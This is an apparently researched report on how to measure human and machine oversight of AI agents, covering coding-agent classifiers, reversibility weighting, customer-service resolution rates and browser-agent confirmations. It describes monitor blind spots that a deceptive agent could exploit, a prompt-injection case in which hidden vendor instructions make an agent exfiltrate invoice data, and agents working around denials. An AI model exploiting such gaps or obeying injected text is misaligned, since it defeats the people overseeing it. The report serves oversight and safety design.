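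Another objection is that machine review leaves nobody accountable. A person who approves an action had a chance to know about it and can be asked to explain it, but when the classifier approves one, the user may never learn that there was a decision. Denials can also go unnoticed, since Codex often works around them without asking anyone. Claude Code keeps a list of recent denials, but the user has to open it. The developer can also change the reviewer without the user's decision. Since March, Anthropic has replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 as the default classifier and started moving reviews to its own servers. But people who approve 97% of prompts, perhaps many of them unread, are accountable mostly in name.

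OpenAI acknowledges that its reviewer can't be relied on against an agent that hides its intent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a request that looks harmless, or stay inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. They recommend other safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic is a little more optimistic. Its classifier ignores the agent's stated reasons, so it could still block a deceptive model if the action itself broke a rule. But Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and said it wasn't seeing models pursue goals of their own in practice. A harmless-looking request would get past most human approvers too, so this is a reason not to rely on approval of single actions, whether by a human or a machine.

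### Reporting human and machine coverage separately

Reporting machine review and human review in separate columns can let an oversight ratio include both without treating them as equivalent. The table does this for the invented 50-call session. In the third row, the user has written a rule that forces a prompt before the final upload. Such rules take effect before the classifier runs.

| Mode | Calls a person decided | Calls a machine decided | Calls neither decided |
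|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Auto mode | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Auto mode with a prompt before the upload | 1 | 4 | 45 |
| Bypass mode | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Keeping the columns separate lets an analyst apply a different catch rate to each. Adding them would give 0.2 reviews per call in Manual mode and 0.1 in auto mode, as if auto mode had half the oversight. Suppose one of the ten calls that prompt the user in Manual mode is dangerous, and each is equally likely to be the one. In Manual mode, a person sees all ten and has a 13.6% chance of catching the dangerous call. In auto mode, the classifier sees only the script and the upload, because the other eight calls are file changes inside the project. If it catches 89% of the dangerous calls it sees, the chance of stopping this one is 17.8%, barely better than in Manual mode. If the dangerous call has to be the script or the upload, the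 chances are 13.6% in Manual mode and 89% in auto mode.

File changes inside the project are usually easier to undo than uploads, so the equal-likelihood version understates the benefit of auto mode. Still, the reviewer's coverage matters as much as its catch rate, and a single combined figure doesn't show either one.

Machine coverage also needs rules about what counts as a review. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that asking another model isn't a trustworthy review unless the system can show that the reviewer got all the material, gave a usable answer and was independent of the agent's provider. In a synthetic test of the paper's own system, a cancelled review could still count as completed. Claude Code is more cautious and denies the action when a verdict is missing. These denials should be counted separately from blocks, because combining them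 would credit the classifier with catching actions it never judged.

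## Weighting oversight by the consequence of the action

An oversight ratio that separates human from machine reviews still counts reading a file and deleting a database as one action each. A team could raise its ratio by having people approve more file reads while nobody reviews the deletions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that even a person shown every tool call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds.

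### The weighted ratio

A consequence weight is a number that makes an action count for more when its possible harm is larger or harder to undo. The weighted oversight ratio uses these numbers in place of plain counts:

Weighted ratio = summed weights of reviewed actions ÷ summed weights of all actions

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions. Eighty are irreversible and have a weight of 100 each, and the other 9,920 have a weight of 1 each, for a total weight of 8,000 + 9,920 = 17,920. People review 1,000 of the actions. If these include all 80 irreversible ones, the reviewed weight is 8,000 + 920 = 8,920 and the weighted ratio is about 50%. If they include none, the reviewed weight is 1,000 and the weighted ratio is 5.6%. The unweighted ratio is 10% in both cases.

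If people picked the 1,000 actions to review at random, their sample would include about eight of the irreversible ones, and the weighted ratio would also be about 10%. The gap between the two ratios therefore measures how well people direct their reviews to the more consequential actions. The size of the gap depends heavily on the weight given to irreversible actions.

| Weight of an irreversible action | Ratio if people review all 80 | Ratio if they review none of the 80 |
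|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 16% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.1% |

Ideally, an action's weight would be the harm to expect if nobody checks it, which is the chance that the action is a mistake multiplied by the damage the mistake would do. If reviewers catch all kinds of mistake equally often, the weighted ratio times their catch rate would then equal the share of expected harm that review prevents. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, review would prevent 6.8% of the harm if it covered all 80 irreversible actions, and 0.8% if it covered none of them. Analysts rarely know how often agents get each kind of action wrong, so they tend to use the damage alone. This gives too much weight to actions such as order confirmations, which a company can't unsend but which agents may almost never get wrong.

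### Anthropic's million tool calls

The 80 in 10,000 matches the API half of Anthropic's February 2026 study, in which 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude scored each of the 998,481 sampled calls for risk and autonomy on scales of 1 to 10. Risk ranged from no consequences if something goes wrong to actions that could cause substantial harm, and autonomy ranged from following explicit instructions to operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores.

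| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
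| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most clusters had low risk scores, while autonomy varied more widely. Few clusters scored high on both risk and autonomy. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest ones were security tests.

These scores would make poor weights. Claude assigned them using its general judgment instead of fixed criteria, and Anthropic treats them as comparative, not absolute. The scale is also compressed, with stolen access keys scoring only 3.5 times as high as meeting reminders. If the 80 irreversible actions in the example had a weight of 6, reviewing all of them would give a weighted ratio of 13.5%, not much higher than the unweighted 10%.

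The study found that 80% of calls had some safeguard and 73% had a person involved, but these figures aren't weighted by consequence either. Human involvement was lower on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (67%), than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more. But a task's complexity differs from its consequence. For example, a payment takes one simple call and may be hard to recover, whereas a user can throw away a bad compiler.

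The study doesn't report how often a person was involved in the irreversible calls, and the weighted share depends heavily on this. With a weight of 100 for irreversible calls and an overall involvement of 73%, the share would be 85% if a person was involved in all the irreversible calls and 41% if in none.

The involvement figures are also upper bounds, because Claude sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when nobody was involved, but rarely made the opposite mistake. If one in ten of the calls labelled as involving a person had nobody involved, the true figure would be 66% rather than 73%.

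They are upper bounds only on the human involvement that a transcript can show, which leaves out any later checks by a customer's staff. Reversibility is just as hard to judge from a transcript, which may show a deletion but not whether a backup exists. Privacy rules stop Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data to find such errors. The company's tools also drop clusters that come from too few customers, which could hide rare but dangerous uses.

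### Reversibility

Researchers have worked out weights based on reversibility in more detail than any others. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers into five classes. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | 333 |
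| R1, restorable | The agent's user can put back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information or destroys something for good | Never act alone | 115 |

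The irreversible class contains 21% of the tools, while 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. The figures are compatible, because agents can call a file-reading tool thousands of times for every message they send. Waghmare and Sufi also rated each tool by its broadest possible effect.

Other schemes score reversibility numerically, such as *POLAR* (2026), which gives each tool call a score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse can score up to 1, an action that a later one can only partly reverse loses points for what isn't recovered, and an action with an external side effect scores 0. If a refund recovers 80% of the value, the score would be 0.8, and an analyst could use the missing 0.2 as the weight. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calculates a reversibility ratio for a whole task from the agent's tools before the agent starts.

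People can disagree about which class an action belongs to. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed a sample with AI suggestions and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the draft list and 67 were higher. Part of the disagreement was about whether to assume that outsiders had seen a change. Because only one coauthor did this review, it is weak evidence of how often independent raters would agree. Suppliers can attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When these hints were mapped to the five classes, the results differed from the draft list for 118 of 481 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask a person.

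The existence of an undo command doesn't settle how consequential an action is either. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of someone else, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's change. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. When they closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft, reopening it recovered the draft from a plain text box in the Chromium and Firefox setups but not in Safari. No setup recovered a draft from a rich-text editor. The test conditions also differed in other ways, so the browser may not fully explain the results, but a single weight for "close tab" would be wrong in some of these cases.

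### Severity, reach and data sensitivity

A scheme that weights oversight by reversibility gives almost no weight to reading, because reading changes nothing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% said they would never let an agent have sensitive data. Yan labels a tool's type of action, the sensitivity of its data and whether it affects anyone besides the user separately, so reading a bank record is a low-consequence type of action on high-sensitivity data.

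Severity is the size of the harm, whether or not someone can repair it. Anthropic's risk scores and its harm scale for flagged sessions are both meant to measure it. Reach is how many people or systems the harm affects. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts MCP tools by both, placing software testing among the low-stakes actions and financial trading among the high-stakes ones. It measures reach by where people use a tool, so a trading tool used mainly in Cyprus counts as having a small reach. The number of people one call can affect is more relevant for weighting an oversight ratio.

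The table applies the four properties to some invented actions.

| Action | Hard to undo | Severe | Wide reach | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one customer's bank records | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Emailing one client the wrong meeting time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Changing a setting for every customer, with the old values saved | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Deleting the only copy of the company's accounts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

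An analyst has to combine the columns. Waghmare and Sufi let the most serious effect decide the class, and Yan's software applies the strictest matching rule. This is cautious, but it would give all four actions above a high weight, including the email about the meeting. If most actions have the same weight, the weighted ratio is no more informative than the unweighted one.

Any scheme requires someone or something to label the actions. Yan's three human annotators agreed closely when they labelled 120 tools from their descriptions. A Claude model, tested on 100 of those tools, matched the annotators' main label for 90% but their full set of action labels for only 69%. When Yan simulated a rule forbidding each type of action, the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked.

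Descriptions and commands can also omit information needed to judge an action's consequences. Developers of the coding agent Cursor found that a command that runs a script can be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents, so they let their machine reviewer open the file before deciding. An analyst who assigns weights later from logs may not have that file.

### Harmless steps that add up

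A deeper problem with weighting single actions is that a series of harmless steps can produce a result the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable.

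Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them dangerous. The last two versions contained the same facts, but one listed everything the agent had done in chronological order, while the other stated the combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked to the supporting events.

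| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

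Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 dangerous requests with either version. Each reviewer also judged only 12 requests, half of them dangerous, so they had little opportunity to tire or to get used to nearly every request being safe. The study can't show whether the new screen would help a developer on the fiftieth prompt of the day.

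The team also built software that tracks which files came from which data. It caught 69 of 80 dangerous requests that made sense only in light of earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of the combined state. Weighting actions one at a time resembles the version without that record, so it would probably miss most such requests. The full version needs complete logs. When logs were partial and the software blocked everything uncertain, one agent finished only 77% of its harmless tasks.

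A simpler fix is to make an action's weight depend on what happened earlier in the session. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard classes every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks to see which calls would have triggered a prompt. The guard would have prompted for approval of the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a rule that prompts only for writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added nine prompts to the 1,895 that the writes-only rule required. However, all 11 extra catches disappeared when web page requests were not treated as a way to leak data.

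In another kind of accumulation, each step causes a small loss. *POLAR* handles this by keeping a running total of loss over a sequence of actions. Both approaches need the whole session, so Anthropic couldn't apply them to its API sample of single calls.

### Telling reviewers what they can undo

The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed already consider whether an action can be reversed when they answer prompts. One relies on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable and would rather make justified deletions personally. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other permissions, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources.

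Salerno and colleagues therefore propose that prompts show whether the user can roll an action back and how, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to recover from. A developer could then quickly approve a deletion that version control can reverse and spend more time on one that it can't. The file tests show that such a label would have to include more than "You can undo this", which would mislead someone whose colleague is about to edit the same file. A more accurate label would name the saved copy and say that restoring it erases later changes.

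### Who should set the weights

Developers already set crude weights. Claude Code's built-in list of actions that need no approval in effect gives those actions a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1. Developers can see how their agents fail across many customers, but they don't know which of a customer's databases have backups. Developers also have a stake in the result. In the example above, a company that reviews all its irreversible actions could report 16%, 50% or 90% by choosing a weight of 10, 100 or 1,000.

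An agent's deployer knows more about local consequences than its developer does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build the means of oversight and deployers to match intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, asks organisations to define which high-stakes or irreversible actions require human approval, and to audit whether that approval remains effective. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people oversee those that are high-impact, irreversible, external or unfamiliar, or about which the system has low confidence. Deployers also have an incentive to assign lower weights, since these mean fewer interruptions for their staff.

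The law can set a minimum level of oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that when an action's irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and people need to be able to intervene before or during it. Deployers could still adjust which actions run automatically, but they could not leave every action to later review.

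Letting users decide how much oversight each kind of action gets worked badly in the one controlled comparison among these sources. Yan had 35 people without software backgrounds set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the agent still had to prompt them about most of the actions the rules covered. They then approved 67% of the prompts for actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who set no rules and were asked about every action. Overall, the rule-setters blocked about 20 percentage points less of this overreach, possibly because they felt they had already done their part. The study was a short simulation, and Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group without random assignment.

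A company could avoid some of the argument over weights by publishing its counts for each class of action and letting readers choose their own. In the example, it would report that people reviewed 80 of 80 irreversible actions and 920 of 9,920 others. A hospital and a games studio could then weight the same counts differently. Anthropic seems to have the labels to publish the share of irreversible calls in its API sample that involved a person.

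## Handoffs and confirmations in customer-service, browser and computer-use agents

Companies that run customer-service agents publish how many conversations were handled without a member of staff, and count a high figure as a success. They mostly don't publish how many actions a person approved. For agents that use a browser or a desktop, the closest equivalent to a coding agent's permission prompt is a request to confirm a purchase or a message.

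### Resolution, containment and handoff rates

The handoff rate, which many companies call the escalation rate, is the share of conversations that the agent passes to a person. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent of the same name, distinguishes between the two terms. A "procedure handoff" is a transfer planned as the last step of a task, such as when the agent collects the details of a claim and passes them to the claims team. An "escalation" happens when the customer asks for a person or seems frustrated, or when a general rule applies. Fin charges for procedure handoffs but not for escalations.

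The containment rate is the share of conversations that the AI agent handles without passing them to a person. Some companies call it the deflection rate, and Zendesk counts any conversation that doesn't end in escalation as deflected. The resolution rate is supposed to be the share in which the agent solved the customer's problem, but customers often leave without saying whether it did.

Fin, a customer-service agent, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks", or gets an answer and then says nothing for 24 hours. A frustrated customer who leaves therefore counts as resolved, and the business using Fin pays $0.99, unless the agent detects the frustration and escalates. If the agent's last message was a question, the same silence counts as abandonment and the business pays nothing. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help,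 Fin cancels the resolution.

Microsoft also counts a session as resolved when the user never responded and the agent's own logic determined that it succeeded. Salesforce counts a resolution when a conversation ends without a handoff, and separately counts resolutions that the customer confirmed and visitors who left before asking anything.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 conversations. In 250, the customer confirms that the answer helped. Another 200 customers get a useful answer and 150 get a useless one, and all 350 leave without replying. Another 200 get an unhelpful answer and ask for a person, but the transfer fails for 70 of them and they give up. A rule sends 150 conversations to staff before the agent can answer, and the remaining 50 visitors say hello and leave.

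| Measure | Conversations counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolution | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |
| Handoff | 280 of 1,000 | 28% |
| Problems the agent really solved | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
| Resolution, with silence after an answer as success | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Containment | 720 of 1,000 | 72% |
| Resolution, counting only conversations the agent could answer | 600 of 800 | 75% |

The last row follows the definition that Fin introduced in July 2026. Until then, the denominator of its resolution rate included conversations in which the agent was active but never had the chance to answer, for example because a company rule sent the topic to staff. In Fin's example, the same 250 resolved conversations give a rate of 33% under the old definition and 50% under the new one. The change makes sense for measuring how good the answers are, but a company can now raise its resolution rate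 by sending all billing disputes to staff, if the agent resolves those least often. Fin also publishes an automation rate, the share of all conversations that the agent resolved, which is 25% in the example under both definitions.

### Rates from named deployments

| Deployment | Date | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's help site | About July 2025 | 84% resolved |
| Salesforce's help site | First year of use | 74% resolved |
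| Salesforce's help site | Up to June 2026 | 70% resolved |
| Fin, on its maker's own support | End of November 2025 | 83% of the conversations it joined, 81% of all |
| Fin, average across customers | March 2026 | 67% resolved |
| Fin, average across customers | June 2026 | 76% resolved |
| Telepass, an Italian toll-payment company | Reported July 2026 | 87% without a person |

The companies selling or using the agents supplied all of these figures. The 84% comes from interviews that Salesforce executives gave to VentureBeat nine months after the site launched its agent, Agentforce. The first-year figure comes from a Salesforce webinar notice, and the 70%, which covers 4.3 million inquiries, comes from Salesforce's announcement of a new product. Carter (2026), in *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*, points out that the 70% has no stated time period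 or independent audit. Carter also reports the Telepass figure and calls it the closest existing evidence that such agents can work alone, but notes the lack of data on how many of those customers came back.

The falling rate on Salesforce's site may reflect harder questions, easier access to staff or a different way of counting. Figures from about the same time also differ. Tableau, a Salesforce company, says in one passage that the agent resolves "more than 85%" of requests and that its resolution rate is "nearly 80%". Salesforce says that in one September week the agent handled over 61,000 requests and resolved more than 39,000, or about 64%.

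Fin's average is also hard to follow over time. The company, formerly called Intercom, put it at 67% across more than 7,000 teams in March 2026. Three months later, Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* reports 76% across more than 8,000 customers and a rise of about one percentage point a month. At that pace, the average would have risen by about three points, not nine. Part of the gap could come from the new denominator, though Fin doesn't say which definition the 76% uses. Salesforce (2026) repeated the 76% figure in September, when it completed its purchase of the company.

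Fin's results on its own support are easier to interpret because Fin's *Sunday Edition #15* (2026) reports both the share of conversations the agent joined (97%) and the share of those it resolved (83%). The agent therefore resolved 81% of all conversations, and 3% never reached it.

### Customers who gave up or couldn't reach a person

Salesforce found on its own site that a low handoff rate can be a bad sign. At first, the agent passed only 1% of conversations to staff. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat that his team was "literally high fiving each other" until they read the conversations, in which frustrated customers asked for a person and the agent kept trying to help. The company made it easier to reach staff, and the handoff rate rose to about 5%. Its chief digital officer said customer satisfaction also rose. He described nearly all of the other 95% as solved,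 but that figure is the containment rate, which counts every conversation not passed to staff. The resolution rate was 84%, so about one conversation in nine was neither resolved nor passed to a person. Under Salesforce's published definitions, these would be people who left before asking a question.

Figures on handoffs can also miss failed transfers. Zendesk's basic measure counts customers as deflected if they ask for a person and never reach one. Its stricter measure excludes any conversation with an attempted escalation, but can still include customers who left without asking for a person or were unhappy with the answer. Intercom doesn't charge for a call to its phone agent if the customer hangs up during the transfer.

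Users have found other errors by reading transcripts. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a post on the company's forum, describes four weeks in which Fin took part in 40 conversations and marked 16 as resolved. The user judged that Fin hadn't solved nine of the 16, which lowers the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post says 12.5%, apparently by mistake). In an earlier thread, bosbeest explained one cause. When staff saw a wrong answer, they corrected it before the customer could ask for a person, and the system recorded an assumed resolution.

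Fin counts a conversation as resolved unless the customer has asked for more help, so the log can record that the agent worked alone even when a member of staff caught its mistake. A measure of oversight should record that correction. In May 2025 the company told customers that a reply from staff would cancel the charge for a resolved conversation, but it then withdrew the statement, and Fin's current pricing page keeps the old rule.

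The error is probably much smaller elsewhere. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a forum thread started by evidueMaker (2026), a user whose team has about 2,000 conversations a month reported that audits had found "only a handful" of false resolutions. In most of them, Fin had given a good answer that the customer ignored or disliked. The two users may also have applied different standards, because one asked whether Fin had solved the problem and the other seems to have asked whether its answer was correct.

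Both audits may miss customers who give up on the chat and send an email instead, because Fin cancels a resolution only when the customer returns to the same conversation. The original poster, who was considering building an auditing product, asked whether anyone had measured this, and nobody offered a rate. One reply suggests exporting the resolved conversations, matching them by customer with emails and phone calls over the next 72 hours, and reading a sample of the matches to exclude contacts about new problems.

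Customer surveys suggest the same, but the best-known comparison is weak evidence. Fin cites the research firm Gartner as finding that vendors report resolving 65% of self-service requests, while only 14% of customers felt their issue was fully resolved. The comparison covers self-service in general, not just AI agents, and Fin uses it to sell its own product. Fin says that product counts only "genuine, positive resolutions", but its pricing page also counts frustrated customers who leave.

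### Who oversees a customer-service agent

The customer isn't the agent's overseer. Customers can't see its tool calls, and they want their own problem solved, which may not be what the company wants. A customer who receives a refund by mistake has no reason to report it, and one who reads that a refund is on its way may leave satisfied even if the agent's request to the payment system failed. A user in the same thread therefore suggested checking the agent's claims against billing records. Counting a customer's "thanks" as a human review would overstate oversight, since the customer couldn't have known whether the refund went through.

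The company's staff oversee the agent by writing rules in advance, taking over conversations and reading some transcripts afterwards. A mistake in a rule affects every conversation it covers. Salesforce told its agent not to discuss competitors and listed them by name. The agent then refused to help customers connect Salesforce to Microsoft Teams. The company replaced the list with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest, which stopped the refusals but left more to the agent's judgment.

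Reading transcripts works best at the start. In the first week, the agent had 126 conversations and Slowey's team read every one. By mid-2025, it was handling about 45,000 a week. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 1,500 hours a week, or about 37 people working full time. If the team still spent four hours a week reading, it would cover 120 conversations, or about one in 375.

Handoffs also need people to receive them. HR Dive reports that Salesforce cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000. At a 5% handoff rate, 45,000 conversations a week produce about 2,250 handoffs, less than one for every two remaining employees, so the remaining staff can probably handle the site's handoffs. A smaller company that cut staff based on an inflated resolution rate could have more trouble.

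### Confirmation, takeover and supervised modes

A browser or computer-use agent usually works in the user's own accounts, so the person who gave it the task can also supervise it. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, paused for confirmation before significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email. It had the user take over to enter passwords and payment details, and required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, used the same kinds of safeguards.

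The confirmation rate is the share of consequential steps at which the agent asks first, and it does not measure how people answer. As with permission prompts, the share of unwanted steps that confirmation stops is the share at which the agent asks multiplied by the share of those requests that people refuse. If the agent asks before 90% of unwanted purchases and the user refuses half of those requests, confirmation stops 45% of the unwanted purchases. Making the agent always ask would raise that only to 50%.

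The information in an approval request also affects how well people understand it. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison of approval screens, people who saw only a short description of the action answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly. Those who also saw the user's instructions and the combined effect of the agent's steps answered 82% correctly. But they reported a heavier workload, 43 against 27 on a standard questionnaire, so people who make many approval decisions a day might stop reading the requests.

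Hossain and colleagues also recommend tying each confirmation to the exact action and asking again if anything changes before it runs. Suppose a user confirms a $40 purchase and the shop adds $12 of insurance on the next page. Unless the agent asks again, the log will record a confirmed purchase even though the user never agreed to pay $52.

Software can block some unauthorised actions without asking a person. The team's monitor blocked every step that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't verify. In 120 runs containing an attack, it cut one agent's unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 and another's from 58 to 7. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The agents used small open models and replayed scripted scenarios, so the results don't describe any commercial browser agent.

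When an agent hands control to the user, often called takeover, the user does the step instead of reviewing the agent's work, so analysts should count takeovers separately from confirmations. Takeover keeps a password away from the agent, but the user may still type it into a page the agent chose. Research cited by Hossain and colleagues found that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them, so a user who takes over on a fake login page could enter the password without questioning it.

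Supervised modes rely on the person watching for as long as the agent is on a site. The natural measure is the share of that time the person spent watching, but software can usually detect only whether the window was open or the mouse moved. Hossain and colleagues also cite a study of agents that click through websites and apps, in which human oversight helped people avoid manipulative designs. It also increased the supervisors' mental load, and they tended to focus on one part of the screen and miss others.

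### The 18-action experiment

In an August 2026 simulation, Yan compared three ways of supervising a personal assistant and found that people who set their own rules blocked less overreach. Participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry, and they received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Of the 121 people who finished, Yan kept 113 after applying exclusion rules set in advance.

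All participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. Participants saw each action described in plain language, with the amount or recipient.

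In the step-by-step group, participants allowed or denied every action. In the automatic group, a Claude model had sorted the actions in advance into eight to allow and ten to refer to the participant. The ten included all seven that went beyond the tasks. In the third group, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

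| | Step-by-step approval | Automatic handling | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions that ran, per person | 2.8 of 7 | 3.2 of 7 | 4.2 of 7 |
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

In the automatic group, the model referred every unrequested action to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. A good confirmation rate can therefore achieve little by itself. People in this group had eight fewer prompts to answer than the step-by-step group and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds rather than eight. They still blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions, though the difference could easily be chance. Because the model never let an unrequested action through, the result doesn't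 show how automatic handling would perform when the model makes mistakes.

The people who wrote rules did worst, mainly because most of their rules were "ask". Of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules prompted the participants about 199, of which they approved 133. The table shows how often each group approved each action when a prompt appeared.

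| Unrequested action | Step-by-step approval | Automatic handling | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
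| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan classified an action as unrequested if the tasks didn't require it, but a traveller may be glad of a call to the airport, and nearly everyone allowed it. Excluding the call, the step-by-step group blocked 68% of the other six actions. It's harder to explain why about a third of that group let the assistant read private messages during a trip to the airport, except by the fact that nothing real was at stake.

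Rule-writers who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so those who did see prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. This can't explain the group's overall result, because the 40% includes everything that the "never" rules blocked. The rules also didn't hold people to their earlier views. Before the simulated day began, participants had said what they wanted the assistant to do in similar cases. "Ask" rules later sent them 56 unrequested actions for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24.

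Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so asking users how they feel wouldn't have revealed the difference. Yan concludes that choosing "ask" decides nothing in advance, though it looks like a cautious compromise. The clearest example is private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though every action in that category went beyond the tasks, and "never" would have blocked the intrusions without interfering with the tasks. Yan suggests that permission screens show examples of what each rule would send back to the user, and offer narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one recipient.

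The 20-point gap in blocking between the rule-writing and step-by-step approval groups is fairly solid. Its plausible range is 8 to 32 points, and it survived a correction for testing several hypotheses. The gap of about 14 points with the automatic group did not survive that correction. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, before Yan enlarged the rule-writing group, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 of those people wrote rules.

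The experiment's results apply only in part to real assistants. People supervised one short day, so habituation had little time to develop, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which is probably far more than a working assistant would attempt. The groups also differed in several ways, so Yan can't tell whether writing the rules caused people to approve more. People in the step-by-step group refused far more often than the coding testers who saw a dangerous command, but the step-by-step group was judging plain-language descriptions of familiar actions.

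### Comparison with coding agents

| Agent | Who oversees | When | Usual measures | Examples of public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | The programmer who set the task, sometimes with a machine reviewer | Before an action, during a turn, and on the finished code | Approvals, interruptions, share of changes reviewed | Anthropic's session studies, GitHub histories |
| Customer service | The company's support staff | When writing rules, after a handoff, and when reading transcripts | Resolution, containment and handoff rates | Self-reported rates from Fin and Salesforce, small audits by users |
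| Browser | The user whose accounts the agent is using | At a confirmation or takeover, or while watching a sensitive site | Share of consequential steps confirmed, share of unwanted requests refused | Yan's simulation of everyday tasks |
| Computer use | The user of the desktop, or an employer that sets limits in advance | The same points, across many applications | The same, plus the share of running time that somebody watched | Hossain and colleagues' simulation of email, document and purchasing tasks |

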